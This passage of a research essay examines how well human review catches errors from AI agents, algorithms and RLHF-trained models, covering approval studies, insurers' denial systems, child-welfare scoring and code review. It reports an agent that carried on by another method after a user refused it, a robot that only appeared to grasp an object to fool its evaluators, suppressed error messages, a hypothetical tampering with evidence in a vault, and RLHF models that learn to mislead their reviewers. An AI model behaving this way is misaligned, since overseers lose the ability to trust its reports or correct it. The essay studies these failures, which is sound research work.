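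| Experiment | Harmful or unauthorised requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Yan, user approves every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People caught a larger share of the bad requests in the experiments that included many of them. Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has a reason to keep looking, while most of Anthropic's testers had seen only harmless prompts before the dangerous one. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and displays, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Harmful requests are presumably rare in ordinary work, which makes Anthropic's design the most realistic of the three in this respect. The other two show that people can catch more than half of the bad requests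 when they are alert and have the relevant facts.

### What developers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

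These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, since anyone who reads a plainly dangerous command carefully should usually refuse it. The two groups are different, but people may also overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because a person who has clicked "allow" 40 times may just be tired or in a hurry.

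Even refusing a request may not prevent the action. One of their interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the earlier refusals.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found little sign that those who reviewed code carefully were also more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code does not make up for failing to review actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in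 the finished program.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more carefully either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not be the cause, since people who delegate more may both hear of more incidents and approve more without close review. The answers are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative of developers.

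*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do (some cases fell into both groups). For example, a user who approves an ordinary command like "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code that file contains. Closer attention to the prompt would do little to prevent this second kind of failure. People seldom report cases where review worked, so these counts don't measure how often it succeeds.

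### Automation bias before AI agents

In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails, as *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. Later researchers found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and often accept its recommendation instead of looking for other information.

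In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished two kinds of error: missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and following the machine's advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners made such errors, and simple practice or instruction didn't remove them. These findings make it less surprising that Anthropic's professional testers did badly and that people in Wu's survey who knew about incidents were not more careful.

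Computer security researchers have also found that people stop noticing warnings they see often. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which few users paid attention to the permissions a phone app requested at installation, and in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones. AI agents combine both problems because they are usually right and ask for approval often.

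### What a catch rate means at high volume

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 200 requests a day and that one in 1,000 is harmful. The agent then makes 0.2 harmful requests a day, or one every five days. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of them, about 0.17 get through each day, or about one every six days. Review has therefore lengthened the interval between harmful actions by less than a day. In a company with 50 such agents, eight or nine harmful actions would go ahead every day.

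A better reviewer takes more time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the full log caught 67.5 per cent of the harmful requests. At that rate, one harmful request in this example would get through about every 15 days. But their median decision took 38.6 seconds, and 200 decisions at that pace would take more than two hours.

They also refused 12.5 per cent of the legitimate requests. At 200 requests a day, that is 25 mistaken refusals a day, or about 185 for each harmful action stopped. People would probably refuse less often at work than in a study where half of the requests are harmful, but then they might also stop fewer harmful actions. The reviewer would have to catch 49 out of 50 harmful actions to let only one through in a working year of 250 days.

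Evidence from a real company seems more reassuring at first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a firm with a mandate to double output, where AI came to write about 90 per cent of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges them. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. Developers merged about the same share as before, and reverts, which undo earlier changes, grew more slowly per developer than pull requests overall.

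However, people did not review all the extra code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The stable merge and revert rates, which are themselves proxies for software quality, therefore can't show that human review kept up. Perhaps the automated reviews worked, or the changes needed little review. Defects may also have gone unnoticed so far, because developers revert a change only after someone finds a problem with it.

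When people in the study reviewed AI-written code, they left about 9 per cent more comments than on other code and took about 20 per cent longer to merge it, which does not suggest that they had stopped caring about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey of public projects, also has mixed results. It compares human review rates at 224 organisations and finds that the rate was typically lower for AI-written pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so the habits of a few prolific people may explain much of it.

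### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An amendment that the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

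Coding agents mostly fall outside this category, so the experiments don't test compliance with the Act, but they are relevant to its assumptions about people. Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command with one click, but about 86 per cent did not. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to expect that making people aware of automation bias will prevent it.

The legal scholar Ben Green argued more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies assign to them. The policies may then do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and shifts the blame to the staff who operate them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed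 oversight works.

The evidence from AI agents supports part of this, since it shows that oversight can fail badly even when the overseer has full authority to refuse. But the catch rates of 60 per cent and more in the smaller experiments are too high to dismiss review as useless. The results strengthen the case for Green's remedy because they vary so much with the setting that an agency can't know how well its own reviewers will do until it tests them.

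After observing a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh reach a similar view of AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. They say effective oversight requires users to have adequate knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it does, meaningful control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. They think developers tend to provide the last, for instance through a confirmation prompt or a pause button, and neglect the first two. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

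These conditions explain the invoice example well, because the reviewer couldn't see the earlier steps. They explain Anthropic's result less well, because the dangerous command was on the screen and the testers were professionals with the power to refuse it in time. The testers seem not to have been paying attention. Passi and Singh recognise this problem elsewhere in the report, noting that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users become complacent.

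### Failures that look like success

These catch rates are all for actions that a person could, in principle, recognise as wrong from a command, an instruction or a log. A proxy failure may have no such visible sign. For example, when a ranking change increases viewing time by promoting hoaxes, the video service's editor is shown a large increase in viewing time.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Thirty-six participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread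 it.

Here M is the checks and G is code that does what the user wanted. A participant who trusted the checks was wrong wherever the checks were wrong. The researchers chose the defects, but an agent optimised to pass the checks could produce defects that are harder to find.

In earlier interviews for the same project, people said that a visible failure made them pay attention again. One had become more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Another said that they looked at little of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". This is a sensible way to save effort when failures are obvious, but it makes people less likely to check cases where the proxy looks good but the goal has suffered.

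Passi and Singh observed such a case in the laboratory. Researchers had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used only one fly. This fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the benchmark marked it as correct. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer.

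Such an examination can take so long that few people would do it for an answer that looks right. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words.

The catch rates for dangerous commands may therefore overstate how well people catch proxy failures. These studies can't show by how much, because none of them offered reviewers a harmful option that scored better on the measure than the harmless one.

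## Where has human review corrected a flawed proxy, and where has it not?

Hospitals, child welfare agencies, insurers and software projects all have people review decisions based on imperfect measures, on which a bad decision can score well. How much this review corrects ranges from a substantial amount to almost nothing.

### Health care: predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the goal is to predict which patients would benefit most. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a paper on choosing data for such predictions, explains that the algorithms used often predict patients' future medical spending instead of how much they would benefit. Spending is easy to measure and usually rises with illness.

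*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely used algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. An algorithm could therefore predict cost perfectly and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

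Doctors who reviewed referrals to the programme could act on things they knew about their patients that the score left out. Even so, their decisions removed only a small part of the bias, far less than training the algorithm to predict health instead of cost would have.

One possible reason is that the doctors didn't know what the score measured. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. Doctors may also have made the same error as the algorithm, since a patient who has seen few doctors will have fewer diagnoses on file as well as lower costs. The bias is also hard to see one patient at a time because it is a difference between groups of patients with equal scores. A doctor who considers only the patients the algorithm puts forward also doesn't see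 the patients it missed.

The researchers found the problem by comparing many patients' scores with their health. They later developed a corrected algorithm, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that they were working with the developer to address the bias. The study covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so doctors elsewhere may do better or worse.

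### Child welfare: what hotline workers knew

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They want to find children in danger without putting other families through an investigation, which can be intrusive and traumatic. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses public records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. Both outcomes are imperfect proxies for danger. For example, a second call may come from the same suspicious neighbour.

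The workers hear the call, which the score doesn't include, and can look up the records. They may overrule the tool, but if the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

For a time, a software fault made the tool read some of its inputs as zero, so workers saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study what people do when a score is wrong. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports. Most of the errors were small.

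Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, workers investigated about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

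Most of these comparisons treat the correctly calculated score as the right answer, although it is only a proxy. The outcomes of the investigations are better evidence. In the same 11 to 15 range, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The hotline workers had evidently recognised real problems in the families whose scores were too low.

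They could do this because their information didn't contain the tool's error. If the tool read a family's history as zero, the worker could still open the correct record. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had time to look and had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer workers who have always had a score might not do as well. The workers still used the tool, since they investigated more high-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones after its introduction.

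However, catching a miscalculated score is different from catching a correctly calculated score that measures the wrong thing. A study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) comes closer to the second problem by comparing the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high score. That policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points for workers using the tool.

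The county then supplied better data, and the same researchers repeated their work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the new results for cases in which workers had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
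| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' decisions thus removed about 60 per cent of the racial gap in investigations that the tool alone would have produced. Part of the reduction came from investigating fewer children overall, but the relative gap also shrank. Black children would have been 36 per cent more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16 per cent more likely under the workers' decisions.

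But the gap was about the same before the tool arrived, so the workers may have declined to adopt the tool's disparity rather than corrected it. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. They add that the workers thought the tool should predict something else, so scoring them on what it does predict is like judging players at "a game they are not actually playing".

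A proxy can also correct its reviewers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children. The researchers suggest that the score led workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. An agency therefore can't assume that every disagreement between a reviewer and the tool is the tool's mistake.

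### Cigna: signing denials in batches

Health insurers promise to pay for medically necessary care and may refuse the rest. In many American states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system that the insurer Cigna used for some of these refusals. The system, called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each illness. If the diagnosis and the treatment didn't match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor.

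Here the proxy is a match on a list. Cigna's doctors had the authority and training to disagree with it, but former employees said the doctors never saw the patient's file. They signed denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about 10 seconds. Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work. At five minutes each, the same cases would have taken 25,000 hours.

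The doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that having doctors review each case would be inefficient and require hiring many more. He said the list was meant to catch care that was unneeded or even harmful. The list also saved money. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to it, staff estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

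Nobody has published a count of how many PXDX denials were wrong. Cigna would have had trouble estimating the number from appeals, because it expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside doctor read the medical record and found that the test was justified.

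A later ProPublica report gives figures for a different part of the company, its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run within the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Patients in these plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so probably fewer than 80 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

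Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anybody care because they take place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that a federal judge in California had let some claims proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge rejected some claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment. In a *Joint Stipulation*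 (2026) filed in August, two other plaintiffs and Cigna asked for more time. They had been due to finish taking witnesses' testimony by 30 September. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

### nH Predict: a dispute over who decides

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates what care patients will need after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group and manages such care for Medicare Advantage patients. The goal is to pay for a nursing facility stay for as long as the patient needs daily skilled care. The alleged proxy is the program's forecast of the length of the stay.

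The patients and their families say that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to refuse coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes strong human review. By its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who examines the patient's clinical information and decides. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a statement by a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, that the program only helps families and care providers plan, and that coverage follows Medicare's criteria and the patient's health plan.

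On paper, these physicians have much better conditions than Cigna's doctors did, but a reviewer with the right information can still be under pressure to agree with the forecast. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. If that is accurate, the forecast had become a target for the people who were supposed to judge it, and their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right.

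The outcome is just as uncertain. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could have come from nH Predict, naviHealth's staff or stricter rules, and it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

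The same order, from March 2026, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could settle some of this, including records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations and what its internal AI Review Board said about the program. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the program's source code or data. The remaining claims are for breach of contract, based on the insurance documents' promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict made them instead.

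The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may not be resolved for some time. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence concerning damages (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

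### Software: code that passes its tests

Developers want code that solves a problem, doesn't break anything else and is easy for colleagues to maintain. Benchmarks for AI coding agents usually measure only whether the code passes a set of automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared these two standards by asking people to review code written by AI.

The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed. None of the 15 was ready to use. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

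METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is larger and used more realistic reviewers. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's shared code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

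The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests after this adjustment, and between half and two thirds without it.

Some rejected changes had failed to fix the problem or had broken other code. Others were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards, which makes more work for maintainers later but may harm nobody else. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. When maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

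These reviewers could see what the tests left out because they read the code and knew the project. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, whereas Cigna's scorecards counted cases cleared. But their decisions were hypothetical, so nobody was waiting for the code or arguing with them. They also rejected almost a third of the human-written changes, which suggests that some rejections came from taste, changed standards or the lack of the project's usual checking tools.

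The results show that reviewers with the right knowledge can find many faults in work that has already passed an automated check. AI agents may still be able to write acceptable code, since each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a change after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models would probably get different results.

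### Why some reviewers corrected more than others

Four conditions could explain why human review corrected some flawed proxies and not others. A reviewer may need information independent of the proxy, enough time to use it, the authority to refuse, and freedom from the target the system is optimized for. The table compares the cases on each condition.

| Case | Independent information | Time | Authority to refuse | Freedom from the target | Result |
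|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care programmes | Doctors' knowledge of their patients | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Small part of the bias removed |
| Allegheny County | The call and the original records | Enough to check records | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | No known target for following the score | Many wrong scores overruled, racial gap well below the tool's |
| Cigna | None, according to former staff | 1.2 seconds on average | Yes, formally | No, scorecards counted cases cleared | No sign of correction at sign-off |
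| nH Predict | Clinical information, according to UnitedHealth | Unknown | Yes, for physicians, according to UnitedHealth | Disputed | Unknown |
| METR's maintainers | The code and knowledge of the project | Paid by the hour | Yes, in a hypothetical decision | Yes | About half of passing changes rejected, after adjustment |

Roughly as one would expect, Allegheny's workers and METR's maintainers, who had most or all of the conditions, corrected a good deal. Cigna's doctors had little besides formal authority, and nothing suggests that they corrected much when they signed. Authority alone seems to help very little, since a doctor who does not see the patient's file has no reason to refuse a particular denial.

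The care programmes fit less well, because their doctors had independent information and could act on it, yet they removed little of the bias. Knowing a patient may not help a doctor see this bias, because it doesn't reveal how the score treats one group compared with another. The hotline workers could spot errors more easily, since a wrong zero in a family's history is visible in that family's own record. Whether review helps therefore seems to depend on whether a single case contains evidence of the error, as well as on the reviewer's working conditions.

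A handful of cases can't prove any of this. The conditions tend to occur together, so comparing Allegheny with Cigna can't show which condition mattered most. The results also have no common scale, since one is a racial gap, another a wrongly calculated score and another a rejected piece of code. Nor are the cases a random sample. Journalists and litigants look for failures, and the researchers in Allegheny could do their work only because the county was unusually open about its software fault.

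Experiments that change one condition at a time would be more convincing. Hossain and colleagues ran one that varied how much information reviewers of an AI agent could see. An insurer could run a similar test on its denials by letting one group of doctors open the patient's file while keeping the scorecards, and removing the scorecards for another group. An outside doctor could then read a random sample of denials from each group and count the wrong ones.

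## What happens when a system is trained to win human approval?

The doctors, hotline workers and software maintainers described above could overrule a system's output, but their verdicts did not change the system's objective. Developers of language models, by contrast, collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Human approval then becomes the basis of the proxy as well as a check on it.

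### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person using RLHF needed less than an hour and about 900 judgements to train the backflip, while writing a scoring formula by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

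The method has three steps, which run side by side during training:

1. *Comparison.* A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. The person may also call them equal or impossible to compare.
2. *Reward modelling.* A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices.
3. *Optimisation.* A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the program, by trial and error, to raise the score.

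If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two clips, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

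People judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did, and the reward model scored the rest. With language models, people judge written answers instead of clips. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the usual forms of feedback: annotators choose between answers or rank them, give a yes or no, or explain what to improve.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score it gets in training. The goal G is correctness, and the proxy M is the training score. The score approximates human judgement, which in turn approximates correctness, so the proxy can fail in two places. First, a model may earn a high score with answers that a reviewer would reject, as when an earlier summarising system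 scored well with barely readable summaries. Second, the score may contain weaknesses copied from human judgement, and answers that exploit those will get past the reviewer too.

### A veto that stays outside training

If the video service's editor only blocks a ranking change, the system is still trained to increase minutes watched, and nothing pushes it towards changes whose faults the editor would miss.

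Now suppose the engineers save the editor's decisions and train the next system to propose changes that the editor will approve. The editor does the same work as before, but the system now searches for any change the editor will approve, including those the editor misjudges. This is the case in the earlier 100-option example where the reviewer's impression R equals M, so the approval adds no new information.

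Selection for human approval can also happen without training, such as when a manager keeps the system with the highest approval rate or engineers resubmit a ranking until it passes. A veto is an independent check only if its results don't influence which proposals come next.

Yet ignoring the reviewer's decisions would waste useful information. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a reviewer notices 15 of the errors. With a plain veto, 85 answers pass, five of them wrong. If the developers train the model on the reviewer's decisions, it may learn to answer those 15 questions correctly, leaving five wrong answers, or it may learn to make the 15 wrong answers look right, leaving 20. The reviewer approves all 100 answers either way, so the approval rate can't show which has happened.

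### What the reviewer cannot see

In an early example from OpenAI's 2017 post, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Even perfectly careful evaluators could have been wrong, because the video gave them too little sense of depth. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

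*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. The reviewer sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and not the full course of events *s*. From *o*, the reviewer forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the average value of the possibilities. Because ordinary RLHF assumes that the reviewer saw everything, it learns to value events by how good they look (G_obs) instead of by their true value (G).

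One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The values below are invented for illustration.

| What happens | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | Success | 10 |
| It fails and the assistant reports the error | An error | −3 |
| It fails and the assistant suppresses the error | Nothing | −5 |
| The assistant never tries | Nothing | 0 |

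Suppose the installation succeeds half of the time. An assistant that reports errors is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3, or 3.5 on average, and one that suppresses them is worth 2.5. But the reviewer can't tell a suppressed error from an installation that nobody tried. A trusting reviewer who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure values the empty log at −0.5. Suppressing errors then appears worth 4.75, so RLHF will train the assistant to do it. With these numbers, honest reporting looks better only if the reviewer puts the chance of a hidden failure above 60 per cent.

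Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) shows it if, compared with a reference policy, it looks better to the reviewer and increases the reviewer's average overestimate of its results. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. In the opposite fault, *overjustification*, a policy reduces the reviewer's underestimates but achieves less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A very suspicious reviewer can cause this, since the assistant then gains by filling the log with evidence.

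They prove that if events determine the observation without any randomness, any policy that appears best but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but does not appear so.

Developers could try to correct for the reviewer's limited view. In four small test cases with a simulated reviewer, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with this correction found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had not fully determined the goal. Some questions can't be settled by any number of comparisons. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the reviewer whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the reviewer's choices can't show how much the user would mind losing them.

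A more capable system might also tamper with what its reviewers see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system searches through plans too complicated for people to follow, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people would approve of. A plan that keeps the diamond safe passes this test, but so does one that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera shows it still in place.

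More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors. But they don't want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might defeat them all, and because it seems dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect against the system guarding the diamond. They would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, since it must have represented the tampering in some form to predict the false picture correctly.

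Training the system to answer honestly is difficult. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases they understand. A system that reports what it has worked out about the vault will match those answers, but so will one that reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when people are fooled. If the people supplying the answers ever make a mistake, the system that imitates human conclusions fits the training data better.

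The vault is a thought experiment for finding weaknesses in training methods, and it doesn't show that any existing system behaves this way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later restated the task as distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to.

### Wrong answers that pass more often

A reviewer who can see everything but has little time to look is in a similar position. Wen and colleagues had such reviewers judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers.

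In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

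For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on other people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Passing those tests predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

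| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often. The acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading and 18.3 in programming, which the paper's abstract misreports as per cent. The relative increase was about 60 per cent in both tasks. On the reading task with the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

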